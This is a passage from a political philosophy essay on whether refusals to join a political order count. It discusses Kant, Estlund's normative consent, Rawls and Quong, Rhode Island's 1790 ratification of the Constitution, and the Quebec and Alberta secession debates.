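Ripstein matches these problems to a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, and argues that none of the three can do its work alone, because a court without enforcement gives no assurance and an enforcer who acts without law is only a strong private person. On this view, Nozick's dominant association never becomes a public authority, however careful its procedures, because it acts for its clients and on its own judgment.

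### Why a harmless refusal is still a wrong

Suppose the downstream farmer has never taken water that wasn't his and doesn't want a court. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant writes that someone in a state of nature harms his neighbours merely by living next to them without shared laws, because he is a constant threat to them. On Kant's view, they needn't wait for him to do something before they act against him.

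For Kant, the refuser wrongs his neighbour by keeping her from having anything securely. As long as he rejects every common law and judge, she can have water in her hands but no enforceable right to the pond. Kant counts it as an injury to act on a principle that makes it impossible for someone else to own things. He also remarks that people can observe in themselves an inclination to lord it over others. An argument based only on predicting how the refuser will behave would be open to Rothbard's complaint that fear of what people might do can justify almost any coercion, but Kant says the duty holds however well disposed people are.

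Kant distinguishes choosing to stay in the state of nature from ordinary wrongdoing. If two farmers both prefer to stay there and raid each other's water, neither wrongs the other, because neither has an enforceable right to it. Yet both do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to stay in a condition where nobody's possessions are safe from violence. Kant calls this a formal wrong, as opposed to a material one. Nozick would have left an independent alone if his methods of judging guilt were reliable, but Kant would not, because the independent would still be using his own method, however reliable it was.

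The 2025 chapter *Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem?* defends a Kantian account of when force needs a justification at all. People may use force on stones without justifying it to them, but they may not use persons as mere means, because persons are ends in themselves. Someone who stops a thief doesn't use him as a mere means, since the thief's moral standing never included a freedom to steal. This argument is convincing about thieves, but it covers the farmer only if refusing a court already violates somebody's right, which he denies.

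Ripstein argues that forcing the neighbour out of the state of nature is consistent with his freedom because it secures his rights. That looks too much like forcing a benefit on him, and Ripstein also says that nobody may force people into arrangements merely because they gain from them. The upstream farmer's claim is a better justification, because her neighbour may be content to own nothing securely but can't decide that for her.

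Kant defines a person's outward freedom as the authority to obey only those external laws to which he could have consented, so his actual consent is not required. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025), which appears in the same Cambridge volume as the chapter on coercion, makes the same point about property, which requires a system of laws to which everyone could freely agree but not anyone's actual agreement to a particular claim. So the farmer's refusal is real, but Kant overrides it. Estlund would go further and call the refusal void. Unlike Hobbes's subject, the farmer is protected by Kant's principle of equality, under which nobody may bind another by law without submitting to a law that could bind him in the same way. His neighbours may therefore force him to become a fellow citizen, but not their subject.

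### Moving away

In the same footnote, Kant says the refuser must either enter a common legal condition or "remove himself from my vicinity". Kant also says the citizen of an existing state may emigrate, taking his movable goods and the price of his land.

When a framework covers the whole world, the farmer can't move outside it. This defeats Rousseau's claim that residence amounts to consent, but Kant's argument holds up better because he never treated staying as agreement. For Kant, the duty to enter a civil condition arises where people can't avoid one another, so having nowhere left to go would, if anything, extend that duty to more people.

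Kant defines neighbours by influence rather than distance. The footnote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* requires a shared constitution among "all people who can mutually exert influence on one another". A hermit whose actions never reach anybody else isn't a neighbour, even if he lives on land claimed under the framework, and its members could satisfy the footnote by leaving him where he is. How many people would be exempt in this way depends on how faint an influence counts. If smoke and infection count, hardly anyone would be. Capps and Rivers take Kant's starting point to be that human beings cannot avoid influencing each other, and Kant thought that trade and overseas settlement had already made violence in one place felt everywhere.

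It also matters who made the contact unavoidable. Kant says that all people have a right to be wherever nature or chance has put them. He considers separately what we may do when "merely our own will" brings us next to another people, and he denies that newcomers in that position may use force to found a union. If a framework expands until it reaches the hermit, its members can hardly justify compelling him on the ground that they happen to be neighbours, since their own expansion made them so.

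### States and peoples without a state

Two states on the same river have the farmers' three problems: neither can bind the other by its own will, neither has assurance, and no court has authority over both. But Kant doesn't allow one state to force the other under a common government. He argues that states already have a lawful constitution inside their borders and have therefore "outgrown" others' coercion into a wider one. A farmer forced into a civil condition had no public law before, whereas outsiders who force a state into one replace the public law its people already live under with one that reflects the outsiders' idea of right.

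In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant describes a congress that any neighbouring state is free to join and that its members can dissolve at any time. He contrasts it with the United States, whose union rests on a constitution and cannot be dissolved. Capps and Rivers argue that he wanted only a rather loose confederation of republics, though many later writers have found in Kant a case for federal world government.

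Of Kant's reasons, only the argument that states have outgrown coercion gives a reluctant state a right to refuse. *Toward Perpetual Peace* also says that, according to reason, states can leave lawlessness only by giving up their wild freedom and forming a single state of peoples, and that a federation is a substitute because states do not want this. If their unwillingness were the only obstacle, a state's refusal would be as wrongful as the farmer's. Elsewhere Kant says that a government over such a vast territory could not protect its members, but that is a practical difficulty that better administration might remove.

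Where no shared law governs states, Kant allowed a state to attack a neighbour that was arming, or even one whose power had merely become formidable. Nozick forbade such attacks. Kant also described an "unjust enemy", a state whose declared policy would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example is a state that violates public treaties. Other states may unite to take away its power to do this, but they may not divide up its territory or abolish it. A state that never signed a treaty hasn't violated one, so the others would have to show that its policy is incompatible with peace for some other reason.

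Kant denies that settlers may force peoples without a state into a civil condition, even though these peoples have no constitution to protect them and the footnote about neighbours mentions "a person (or a people)". He discusses Native Americans, the Khoikhoi of southern Africa and Aboriginal Australians. He holds that peoples may use their own land as they please, so herders may resist hunters who try to dictate how they live on it, and farmers may resist herders. Settlers may occupy the land of nomadic peoples only by contract, and may not take advantage of their ignorance in making one.

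Kant considers the objection that the whole earth might still be lawless if founders had always been so scrupulous. He replies that revolutionaries use the same excuse when they propose to be unjust once and for all so that justice can flourish afterwards.

It is hard to see why the upstream farmer may then use force on her neighbour. Perhaps the best explanation is again that the settlers chose to come, whereas the two farmers found themselves on the same stream. But nature and chance put the settlers' grandchildren where they are, just as they put the farmers, and Kant's rule about newcomers doesn't cover them. If the grandchildren may use the force that their grandparents could not, a people loses its protection after two generations. If they may not, two groups can live side by side indefinitely without either having a right to compel the other, which is the situation the postulate was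 supposed to end.

### Some state, or this one?

A third farmer might live on a ridge between two valleys, each with a fair court. Kant may have shown that he must live under a court, but not which one. Simmons raised this objection against theories of political duty in general in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He argued that a duty to support justice is owed everywhere, so it can't explain a special tie to one's own state. He imagined an institute in Montana for the advancement of philosophers, which treats its members justly and then demands dues from a philosopher who never joined. The institute can't acquire a claim on him by declaring that its rules apply to him, however just it is.

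Simmons was replying in part to John Rawls, who held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. The duty is natural in that people have it without having promised anything. Jeremy Waldron's *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) defends this duty and draws on Kant to explain what it means for an institution to apply to someone. Some institutions do justice among a limited group of people, typically those who live close together and would otherwise fight over the same resources. A person belongs to that group because his own claims are among those that need settling. If an institution is already settling them fairly and effectively, and rival institutions would defeat the purpose, he ought to accept it. The downstream farmer has a dispute that needs settling every August, while the philosopher can live his whole life without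 one that the institute in Montana needs to resolve.

By this reasoning, the farmer on the ridge should use the court of whichever valley he shares water with. If he shares water with both, the two courts have to coordinate or merge. When some dangers can reach everyone, the same reasoning points towards a single body for the whole world, at least for those dangers. It gives that body no claim over matters that people in one valley can settle among themselves.

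Waldron's reply works best once an institution is running. Before then, there may be several fair proposals and no body to support. The reply also has trouble with Simmons's case of a state that annexes its neighbour and governs the inhabitants justly, because the annexer's institutions now exist and apply to them. Waldron can answer that the annexer began by undermining institutions that were already doing justice there. That answer helps a reluctant state if it was already just. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* points out that people today rarely live in a state of nature, so in practice Kant's duty to enter a state becomes a duty to maintain the one they are in, with a right to move to another. A citizen of a reluctant state who helped outsiders overthrow its government for the sake of a better framework would breach that duty.

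### Who may begin

Someone has to compel the neighbour before any common authority exists. If the upstream farmer forces her neighbour to appear before a judge, she acts on her own will and judgement, but Kant's argument began by denying that one person's will can bind another.

Kant partly concedes this. In the state of nature, he writes, someone who resists a neighbour unwilling to join a civil condition has no better legal title than that neighbour, and differs only in acting as a civil condition would require. Kant also calls possessions provisional until public law confirms them. The upstream farmer's force is provisional in the same way, and whether it was rightful depends on whether she then begins a civil condition by setting up a court that can rule against her. Without such a court, she keeps the final say and has only conquered her neighbour.

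Recent scholars disagree about what kind of duty she is carrying out. Capps and Rivers think it is an enforceable duty that the farmers owe each other. They also think the postulate tells people how to recognise law, by understanding actual legal systems as imperfect expressions of the just state that reason requires. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* agrees that she may compel her neighbour, but argues that the duty to found a state can't itself be a legal duty, because enforcing it would require an earlier state, which would require another before it, and so on. Somebody must therefore act from respect for morality alone. Kant saw the same problem in an established state, where the ruler is also human and has no one above him to coerce him into ruling justly. The farmer who is forced into court therefore has to rely, at first, on his neighbour's good will, even though the court's purpose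 is to free people from that kind of dependence.

Kant's principle of equality rules out some ways of establishing a civil condition. One farmer may not appoint herself judge, or set up a court that hears only complaints against her neighbour. But suppose she proposes an honest judge from her side of the valley and he proposes an equally honest one from his. Kant permits each to compel the other to enter a civil condition, but neither has a right to choose the judge, so if they can't agree, the stronger farmer will choose.

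## Estlund's flight attendant and refusals that do not count

Kant overrides the downstream farmer's refusal, whereas the American philosopher David Estlund thinks some refusals have no effect in the first place. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a survivor called Joe to do as she says, and he refuses.

Joe has some duties whatever he says, and most people would agree that he does wrong by refusing. Estlund asks whether Joe also has a duty to follow the attendant's orders. Anyone who thinks that authority always requires consent must say that Joe escapes this duty because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Joe didn't consent by boarding either. *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (Estlund 2005), an earlier version of the argument, assumes that people can't consent without realising it.

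Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require an action by commanding it. The command itself has to be a reason to act. Suppose a tyrant's petulant child orders a minister to leave the palace, and the tyrant will attack the population if the minister stays. The minister must leave, but only to prevent the attack. An authority's commands can still be binding when they are modestly mistaken. If the attendant sends Joe for bandages, and Joe rightly thinks that someone should find fresh water first, Estlund believes that Joe must still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

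Edmundson adds a survivor, George "Foghorn" Wilson, a former child actor whose booming voice makes him easy to follow. The others should do as he says because they need to coordinate. Estlund replies that their duty ends once Foghorn points them the wrong way, so Foghorn is a leader without authority.

### The argument in steps

Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, sets out the argument for citizens of a democracy. Shortened and applied to Joe, it runs:

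1. If Joe agreed to obey the attendant, he would be under her authority.
2. If a refusal is void, the person who refuses is under the same authority as if he had agreed.
3. A refusal to accept authority is void if refusing is wrong.
4. Joe's refusal is wrong.
5. So Joe is under the attendant's authority even though he refused.

Estlund extends this to people who were never asked, which includes most citizens of most states. If a citizen's refusal would have been void, asking her would not have let her block the authority, so she can't complain that she missed the chance to refuse.

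Believers in actual consent accept step 1, step 2 is a definition, and step 4 is easy to accept after a plane crash. Estlund supports step 3 by pointing to an asymmetry between consent and refusal. Everyone agrees that consent is sometimes void. Permission to borrow a car is arguably void if the owner doesn't know that the borrower has no licence, and many philosophers hold that nobody can become a slave by agreeing to it, however sincerely. If consent has to meet standards before it counts, Estlund sees no reason why a refusal should count without meeting any.

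There may be a reason to void some agreements but not refusals, though. Someone who cares about freedom can accept voiding an agreement to become a slave, because that keeps a person free, but reject voiding a refusal, because that puts him under someone else's orders. The asymmetry makes void refusals conceivable, but the argument for them still rests mainly on the example of Joe.

Normative consent also differs from the hypothetical consent that doctors rely on, because it depends on what a person ought to choose, not what they would choose. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, a later chapter by Estlund, an unconscious saxophonist needs an operation in which he would lose the fingers of his left hand. Without it, a disease will spread and leave him unable to sing. His doctors try to work out which loss he would have chosen, given what he actually cares about. If the survivors asked what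 Joe would choose, the answer would be that he refuses.

A person's own aims can still affect what he ought to choose. Jen has told Len that she will help him clean the garage on some Saturday soon, and he asks her to follow his directions tomorrow. If she has other significant plans, she may refuse, and if she does, Len has no authority over her. If she has no such plans, refusing may be wrong. A holdout's existing commitments could likewise make a refusal permissible, and on Estlund's view a permissible refusal would prevent the framework from having authority over the holdout.

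### When a wrongful refusal still counts

Outside cases of authority, a refusal is usually effective even when it is wrong to refuse. Suppose a woman has lent her car to a friend several times, and now asks to borrow his for a trip to the cinema. He isn't using it, but he says no. Estlund agrees that the friend acts wrongly and that she still may not take the car. Sex is an even clearer case, because a refusal makes any sexual contact wrong even if refusing breaks a promise to a partner.

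Estlund also gives the example of a man who never lets his roommate play the stereo. Estlund thinks that after enough refusals, the next one is void and the roommate may play the stereo anyway. Edmundson says the man has forfeited his right to object, which Estlund regards as the same idea. But the man forfeits that right by abusing it repeatedly, while Joe has refused only once. A state that declines a framework on the day it opens has not abused a right either. Edmundson's explanation therefore fits the stereo case but does not support step 3.

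Edmundson also imagines a rich man who refuses to give the $5 bill in his hand to a destitute person who needs food. If the need is extreme, the destitute person might be justified in taking the money, but it would be strange to say the rich man had given it to him. Estlund notes that Gopal Sreenivasan raised a similar objection in *Oh, But You Should Have* (2009).

Estlund replies that a gift would allow the destitute person to do things, such as guarding the money against the man who had it before. Voiding a refusal of authority doesn't permit anyone to do anything; it only puts the person who refused under a duty to obey. This also distinguishes Joe from the owner of the car, since voiding the owner's refusal would let someone else take his property.

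Edmundson's other case does involve authority. A man ought to have agreed to help a friend move by following the friend's directions, but he didn't. Edmundson finds it odd to treat him as if he had agreed. Estlund concedes that the friend has nothing to be grateful for, but insists that the man has the same duty to obey.

The distinction between duties and interference answers the $5 example, but it needs its own justification. In the later chapter, Estlund suggests that people have a weightier interest in avoiding interference than in avoiding duties. It is hard to believe that this is always true, since a duty to pay a large share of one's income in tax seems a heavier burden than lending a car for an evening. Estlund calls the matter "an important unanswered question" and says that nobody should accept his theory until someone has done more work on it.

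### A duty to obey is not a licence to use force

The same distinction limits what the founders of a framework could gain from Estlund's argument. He uses "legitimacy" for the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands, and he separates it from authority. The attendant may have authority over Joe without having the right to tie him to a seat. Estlund says people have a right to make some wrong choices without interference. He leaves open whether enforcing a law is like sex, which is impermissible after a refusal even if the refusal was wrong, though he later says he doubts that it is.

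A holdout whose refusal is void would therefore do wrong by disobeying, but the founders would need another argument to justify isolating him or including him by force. They may well have one if he is building a weapon. That argument would rest on the danger to other people and would not depend on his consent, real or imputed.

Refusing a whole political order is also less obviously wrong than Joe's refusal. The attendant needs brief help with a plainly urgent task, while a state wants obedience for life. Estlund's argument about states starts from a "compliance gap", the shortfall in obedience compared with a society whose members believe that the law binds them. He cites an official estimate that tax evasion within the United States cost $353 billion in 2001. He argues that if a promise to obey would help close a serious gap, each person would have a duty to make that promise if asked.

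Henry Richardson, another critic, doubts that an established democracy needs such promises, because ordinary trust may already assure people that others will comply. Estlund acknowledges that his reply depends on conjectures about why people break the law. His argument applies even less well to a framework that nobody can break. Everyone would comply with it whether or not they had promised to, so its founders would need some other reason why refusing it was wrong.

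### Whether consent adds anything

A critic might accept that Joe must obey and ask why Estlund mentions consent at all. The injured need help and the attendant knows how to organise it, which seems reason enough for Joe to obey. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made this objection to hypothetical consent in general, arguing that whatever makes a thing worthy of consent justifies it, rather than the hypothetical consent itself.

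Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher in Rawls's tradition, explains a nearly identical case without appealing to consent. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he describes a doctor who starts giving orders to bystanders after an accident. The bystanders have a duty of justice to help the victims, and they will fulfil it better by following her orders than by relying on their own judgement. Quong thinks this gives her authority over them, within limits.

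Estlund answers that urgent or valuable tasks don't always create authority. If someone's religion is true, a temple to his god might have great value, but other people needn't obey his orders to build it. Estlund says this is because they may refuse to accept the builder's authority, whereas Joe may not refuse the attendant's. Quong can explain the difference too, because people have a duty of justice to help accident victims but not to build temples. Quong's explanation is simpler and doesn't claim to preserve consent. Estlund accepts that authority may always have some more direct basis, but he thinks his critics must show that it does.

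### Rawls and Quong on unreasonable citizens

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) applies a similar device to the use of force. Rawls thought citizens of a free society would always disagree about religion and the good life, so he didn't require everyone to accept the basic terms of the constitution. In his view, political power is legitimate if reasonable citizens could accept those terms, whether or not anyone has consented.

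Some doctrines reject democratic freedoms altogether, and Rawls writes in a footnote that this "gives us the practical task of containing them—like war and disease". "Them" refers to the doctrines, and he wasn't proposing to quarantine the people who believe them. Pennanen points out in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never specifies what containment means. But he thought that suppressing political speech, even subversive speech, partly suspends democracy, and he allowed it only in a constitutional emergency.

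Quong would let the state act earlier. He counts people as unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, or that reasonable people will disagree about how to live. The state doesn't have to justify its basic principles in terms these people accept. They still have the same rights as other citizens, including rights they would deny to others.

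On Quong's account, they have no protected right to pursue unreasonable aims. Neo-Nazis who march to proclaim that some citizens lack equal standing have no more right to do so than thieves have to steal. Quong adds that the state should often leave them alone anyway, because governments may abuse a power to suppress minorities. Parents who choose an illiberal religious school have a stronger claim because they are also pursuing some reasonable interests, which the state must weigh against its reasons for intervening.

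This protects a dissenter who is already a citizen. A holdout may deny being a member, and Quong doesn't claim to show why an outsider should join. He says his project assumes basic liberal ideas and works out what follows for people who share them.

### Who decides

Estlund thinks the moral truth determines whether a refusal is wrong, whatever anyone believes about it. But he denies that knowing the truth gives a person the right to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that a justification for authority or force must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, including some that are mistaken. Estlund suggests that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that others may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Some views are not qualified, so an objection from someone who wants his own race to rule the others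 carries no weight.

This helps principled holdouts, because the founders can't dismiss an objection just by showing that it is false. A pacifist may be wrong about armies and still have a qualified objection to joining an armed league. But somebody has to decide which objections are qualified, and founders who want everyone to join have an interest in accepting few objections. Pennanen cites Martha Nussbaum's argument that Rawls's definition of reasonableness is so strict that it could exclude major religions whose followers respect their fellow citizens. He also cites Anthony Laden, who points out that the stronger party can impose its understanding of the weaker one even when both argue in good faith. An independent judge who could rule against the founders would reduce this danger, though a holdout might reject the judge too.

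Matt Sleat, another critic whom Pennanen discusses, accepts that people dividing a cake fairly can disregard a guest who wants all of it. But he denies that forcing the result on the guest is therefore consistent with the guest's freedom. James Bohman and Henry Richardson argue that when theorists ask what everyone "can accept", the answer depends entirely on their standard of reasonableness, and that it would be franker to stop talking about acceptance.

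Estlund has moved some way towards that conclusion. In 2008 he said that normative consent keeps some connection to the will. In the later chapter, he calls its distinctive part "anti-voluntarist", because it gives a person's will no effect when that person uses it wrongly. He also does not think that actual consent is enough to justify force, because people change their minds. He sees no justification for holding a middle-aged citizen to terms accepted at college.

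Estlund does preserve consent for people who can permissibly refuse, such as Jen when she has other plans for Saturday, but he replaces Joe's consent with a judgement about what Joe ought to have said.

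## Rhode Island and Quebec: refusing to join and asking to leave

Estlund asked whether a refusal counts. The American states that had adopted the Constitution by 1790 tried to make Rhode Island's refusal too expensive to keep up, but they never denied that it counted.

### Nine states out of thirteen

Before 1788 the thirteen states belonged to a league under the Articles of Confederation, which they could amend only if all thirteen legislatures agreed. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to levy a 5 per cent import duty to pay the debts of the War of Independence. Only Rhode Island's legislature refused, and the proposal failed. *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023) recounts that people elsewhere then blamed Rhode Island for the whole country's economic troubles.

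The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 avoided that veto through Article VII, which brought the Constitution into force once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that ratified. Buchanan and Tullock's remedy for holdouts was to let a large majority bind everyone. Like that remedy, Article VII kept any one state from demanding concessions as the last to consent, but it did not let the nine bind the remaining four. This is close to Locke's account of founding a political society, in which the founders unite and leave everyone else with the liberty they had before.

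Rhode Island still lost some of what it had before. It had belonged to a union that its members called perpetual, which gave it a right to trade in the other states and a veto over any change to its terms. By the end of 1789, every other member had left that union for the new one.

Rhode Island's legislature rejected three attempts to send delegates to the convention. In March 1787 the members voted two to one against. In May the lower house agreed but the upper house refused, and in June the upper house agreed but the lower house refused. The legislature later explained to Congress that under state law only the people could choose such delegates. The deputies from Newport and Providence, the two main ports, protested that earlier legislatures had agreed to conventions without anyone thinking this violated the citizens' rights.

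The ruling Country party had a practical reason to stay out. It was paying off the state's war debt, about £153,000, in paper money that had fallen to a sixth of its face value by April 1787 and to a fifteenth by October 1789. The Constitution banned state paper money, so joining early might have stopped the scheme before it was finished. Many Rhode Islanders also objected to a strong central government on principle, and their opposition grew when outsiders proposed dividing the state among its neighbours.

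The party's leaders wanted to delay joining until the state had finished paying off its debt in paper money, which membership would forbid. They don't fit neatly into either type of holdout, because they weren't demanding better terms from the other states, as a strategic holdout would, and had no lasting objection to the Constitution. By September 1789 the state had paid its creditors or cancelled the claims of those who refused the paper money, and the leaders began looking for a way to ratify without seeming to have changed their minds.

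In March 1788 Rhode Island's legislature put the Constitution to a popular vote, and voters rejected it by 2,714 to 238. Federalists, who supported the Constitution, wanted a convention instead and boycotted the vote in Newport and Providence. Providence had about 500 eligible voters and recorded one vote, against. Newport, with 300 to 400, recorded ten against and one in favour. Even if every eligible voter in both towns had voted yes, the Constitution would have lost by more than two to one.

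### The Senate's bill

On 24 June 1788 news arrived that New Hampshire had become the ninth state to ratify the Constitution, but Rhode Island's legislature kept rejecting motions for a convention, by 40 to 14 that October and by 34 to 12 in January. In May 1789 it promised to collect the same import duties as Congress without joining, which Federalists called a "sham acquiescence".

Congress then set 15 January 1790 as the date economic sanctions would begin unless Rhode Island had called a convention. On Sunday 17 January, the state's upper house split four to four, and Governor John Collins cast the deciding vote for a convention. His party dropped him from its list of candidates. The convention met in March and adjourned without voting on the Constitution.

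On 18 May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off all trade between Rhode Island and the other states by land and sea. Offenders would lose their goods, pay a $500 fine and spend up to six months in prison. The bill also demanded $25,000 from Rhode Island for its share of the old union's expenses. The next day Vice President John Adams called staying out a "solitary selfish and unsocial system" in *John Adams to William Ellery, 19 May 1790*. If the inland towns still refused, he wrote, the seaports should adopt the Constitution for themselves and ask Congress to protect them, as he thought they should have done long ago.

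Providence was already preparing to do so. Its town meeting told its delegates to meet those of Newport and other towns if the convention rejected the Constitution, and authorized them to apply to Congress for protection.

The convention met again in Newport on 24 May. One Federalist delegate estimated that the opponents began the week with a majority of twelve. On 29 May the delegates ratified by 34 to 32, with five opponents voting in favour and four more not voting. The House of Representatives had only referred the trade bill to a committee by then, so the embargo never took effect.

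### Whether the vote was consent

Senator William Maclay, who led the opposition to the bill, compared it to a robber's dagger. A robber threatens to take what his victim has a right to keep, and the comparison seems fair because Rhode Islanders had a right to the trade they stood to lose. Under the Articles, the people of each state could trade freely in the others, and Rhode Islanders had done nothing to forfeit that right except decline a new agreement. If states had normally been free to choose their trading partners, the Senate would only have been threatening to withhold a favour. The bill also went beyond a refusal to deal with Rhode Island, because it could have sent a Boston merchant to prison for continuing to trade with Newport.

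The other states could have argued that they were protecting themselves, since foreign goods might have entered through Rhode Island at low duties and crossed the border untaxed. But customs posts could have dealt with that, and Rhode Island had already promised to charge the same duties. An embargo on all trade goes so far beyond what is needed to prevent smuggling that it makes sense mainly as pressure to join, and the principle of least restrictive means would rule it out.

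It is less clear that the threat changed the result. The debt was gone, which removed the Country party's main reason for delay. On 26 April, two days before the Senate took up the question, the town of Portsmouth told its delegates to ratify, though there had been talk of some sanction for months. The new governor, Arthur Fenner, wrote to President Washington that many influential opponents had already changed their minds. But Fenner had interests of his own. According to an editorial note in Adams's papers, a Newport Federalist reported that the governor's support depended on whether an ally kept his job as customs collector in Providence. The vote was 34 to 32. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the embargo, the threat from Providence and the customs job could each have been decisive.

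Providence and Newport had wanted to join all along, and the convention gave them what they had asked for. For the inland towns, the price of refusing was the loss of their trade and perhaps of their ports. Simmons's condition that dissent must not have prohibitive consequences was meant for tacit consent, but it is hard to see why an express vote should escape it altogether. (International law now voids a treaty that a state accepts under an unlawful threat of force, but is much less clear about economic pressure.)

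People who give in to pressure may later accept the result, and staying when they are free to leave is better evidence of consent than the original vote. Rhode Island could never provide that evidence, because the Constitution contained no procedure for leaving.

### Staying out of Canada and getting out of it

When Britain's North American colonies formed a federation in 1867, Prince Edward Island and Newfoundland chose not to join, and nobody forced them to. Prince Edward Island joined six years later, and Newfoundland in 1949.

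Nova Scotia's legislature approved the union, but in September 1867 opponents won 18 of the province's 19 federal seats and 36 of the 38 seats in the provincial legislature. Their leader, Joseph Howe, went to London to ask for Nova Scotia's release. The colonial secretary refused, because New Brunswick had relied on Nova Scotia's membership when it joined and the members had already taken on "vast obligations, political and commercial". A colony that declined in 1865 could therefore stay out for as long as it liked, but Nova Scotia, whose legislature had agreed to join, could not leave a few months later.

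The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998) retells this history and adds a third kind of refusal, in which a member rejects its partners' new terms without asking to leave. In 1982 Canada adopted a charter of rights and new rules for amending its constitution. Quebec's government refused to agree, but the changes bound Quebec anyway. The judges point out that the charter limits federal power as much as provincial power, and that a provincial legislature may override some of the rights in it. These are real concessions to a reluctant province, but they don't mean that it consented.

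### The duty to negotiate

In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected a proposal for sovereignty by about one percentage point. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could secede without first negotiating with the rest of Canada.

The court held that Quebec could not secede unilaterally. Secession would change how Canadian territory is governed, so it requires a constitutional amendment, and an amendment requires negotiation. Quebec's strongest argument was that if the will of the people made the constitution, the will of the people in Quebec should be enough to leave it. The judges replied that a province's representatives can commit it to rules that bind it in the future, and that those rules determine which majority must agree to a change. A referendum therefore has no direct legal effect, however large the majority.

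They also said that if a clear majority in Quebec voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the federal government and the other provinces would have a duty to negotiate. The talks would have to cover the national debt, borders and the rights of minorities. Quebec could not insist on leaving and bargain only over the details, because the others would then have nothing to decide. The others, however, could not refuse to consider secession.

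The court admitted that honest negotiations might still fail, and declined to say what would happen then. The scheme is weak here because a province that wants to leave now needs its partners' agreement, and they can demand large concessions for it, as the tenth person did in the example of the project worth 100. The main restraint on them is reputation. Quebec might declare independence illegally and succeed if other countries recognised it, and the court thought those countries would consider how each side had behaved. Recognition still wouldn't make the secession lawful after the fact.

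International law gave Quebec no right to secede either. The judges recognised such a right for colonies and for peoples under foreign domination, and possibly for a people shut out of government within its own state. Quebecers took a full part in Canadian politics, so none of these categories applied to them.

The court left it to politicians to decide what counts as a clear question and a clear majority. Parliament's Clarity Act (2000) gave that decision to the federal House of Commons. The Government of Canada's *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity* justifies this on the ground that the House is the only institution elected to represent all Canadians. That is a good reason for the House to decide what Canada will do, but it doesn't make the House impartial, since Quebec's members are a minority in it. Quebec's legislature answered with its own law, under which 50 per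 cent plus one vote is enough, so each side now claims the final decision for itself.

### Peoples who would stay

The Cree of northern Quebec held their own vote a few days before Quebec's 1995 referendum. About 96 per cent voted against Quebec taking them and their territory out of Canada. Their council took part in the Supreme Court case. The judges found no unilateral right to secede, so they did not have to decide whether the Cree could keep their land in Canada. But they held that negotiations would have to take account of Indigenous peoples' rights, and doubted that Canada would divide easily along Quebec's existing provincial boundary.

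If Quebec is entitled to leave Canada because most Quebecers want to, the Cree can make the same argument for leaving Quebec. They can add that they would only be asking to keep the country and the constitutional protections they already have. Quebec could answer that a new state needs secure borders and that the north is part of the province, but Canada could object to Quebec's secession on the same grounds.

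Alberta, where resentment of the federal government is strong, held a more recent vote. ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) reports that Premier Danielle Smith opposed independence but called a referendum under pressure from separatists in her party. The ballot of 19 October 2026, reproduced in Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026), offered a choice between remaining a province and starting the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. With 89 per cent of the votes counted, about 75 per cent were for remaining, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026). Smith promised not to call another vote on separation while she is premier.

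A separatist leader concluded that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province deserved better treatment. Official turnout was 70.4 per cent (Chong 2026, *Referendum Official Results*), so only about 17 or 18 per cent of eligible voters chose the separatist option. First Nations communities overwhelmingly supported Canada, according to the Alberta commentator Dave Cournoyer (2026, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*).

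Even if the separatists had won, negotiations with Ottawa would probably not have started, since voters would have been asking for another referendum and not yet for independence. That second referendum was called "binding", and it might have bound Alberta's government to seek separation, but under the 1998 ruling it could not have bound anyone else to grant it.

### Two accounts of the right to leave

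The philosopher Allen Buchanan compares secession to revolution and argues that a group may leave unilaterally only as a last resort against serious injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* lists three such injustices: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent breach of agreements to let a group govern itself. *Secession as a remedial right*, by the Montreal philosopher Seymour (2007), explains that under this theory being a nation is not enough to justify leaving unilaterally. An advantage of Buchanan's view is that it rewards good behaviour, because only an unjust state can lose its territory.

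Christopher Wellman bases the right to secede on self-determination and does not require that the group has been wronged. In his view, a group may secede if most people in its territory vote to, and if both the new state and the one it leaves could perform a state's basic functions. He argues that a state is entitled to its territory because it needs the land to keep order and protect rights. If both sides could do this separately, the existing state no longer has that reason for keeping people who want to leave.

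Harry Beran reached a similar conclusion by starting from consent. In *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), he argued that a society of free people should let any territorially concentrated group leave if it wants to and leaving is morally and practically possible. A group might not qualify if it were too small to govern itself, planned to oppress a minority, or occupied an area the rest of the state could not do without.

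Under Buchanan's theory, Quebec has no right to leave. The constitutional changes of 1982 came closest to breaking an agreement on self-government, but they left the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces as it was. Wellman and Beran would let Quebec leave after a majority vote, since it could plainly govern itself and the rest of Canada could probably manage without it. The Supreme Court takes a position between these two. It holds that a majority's wish to leave carries weight even where nobody has suffered an injustice, but that the majority cannot act alone.

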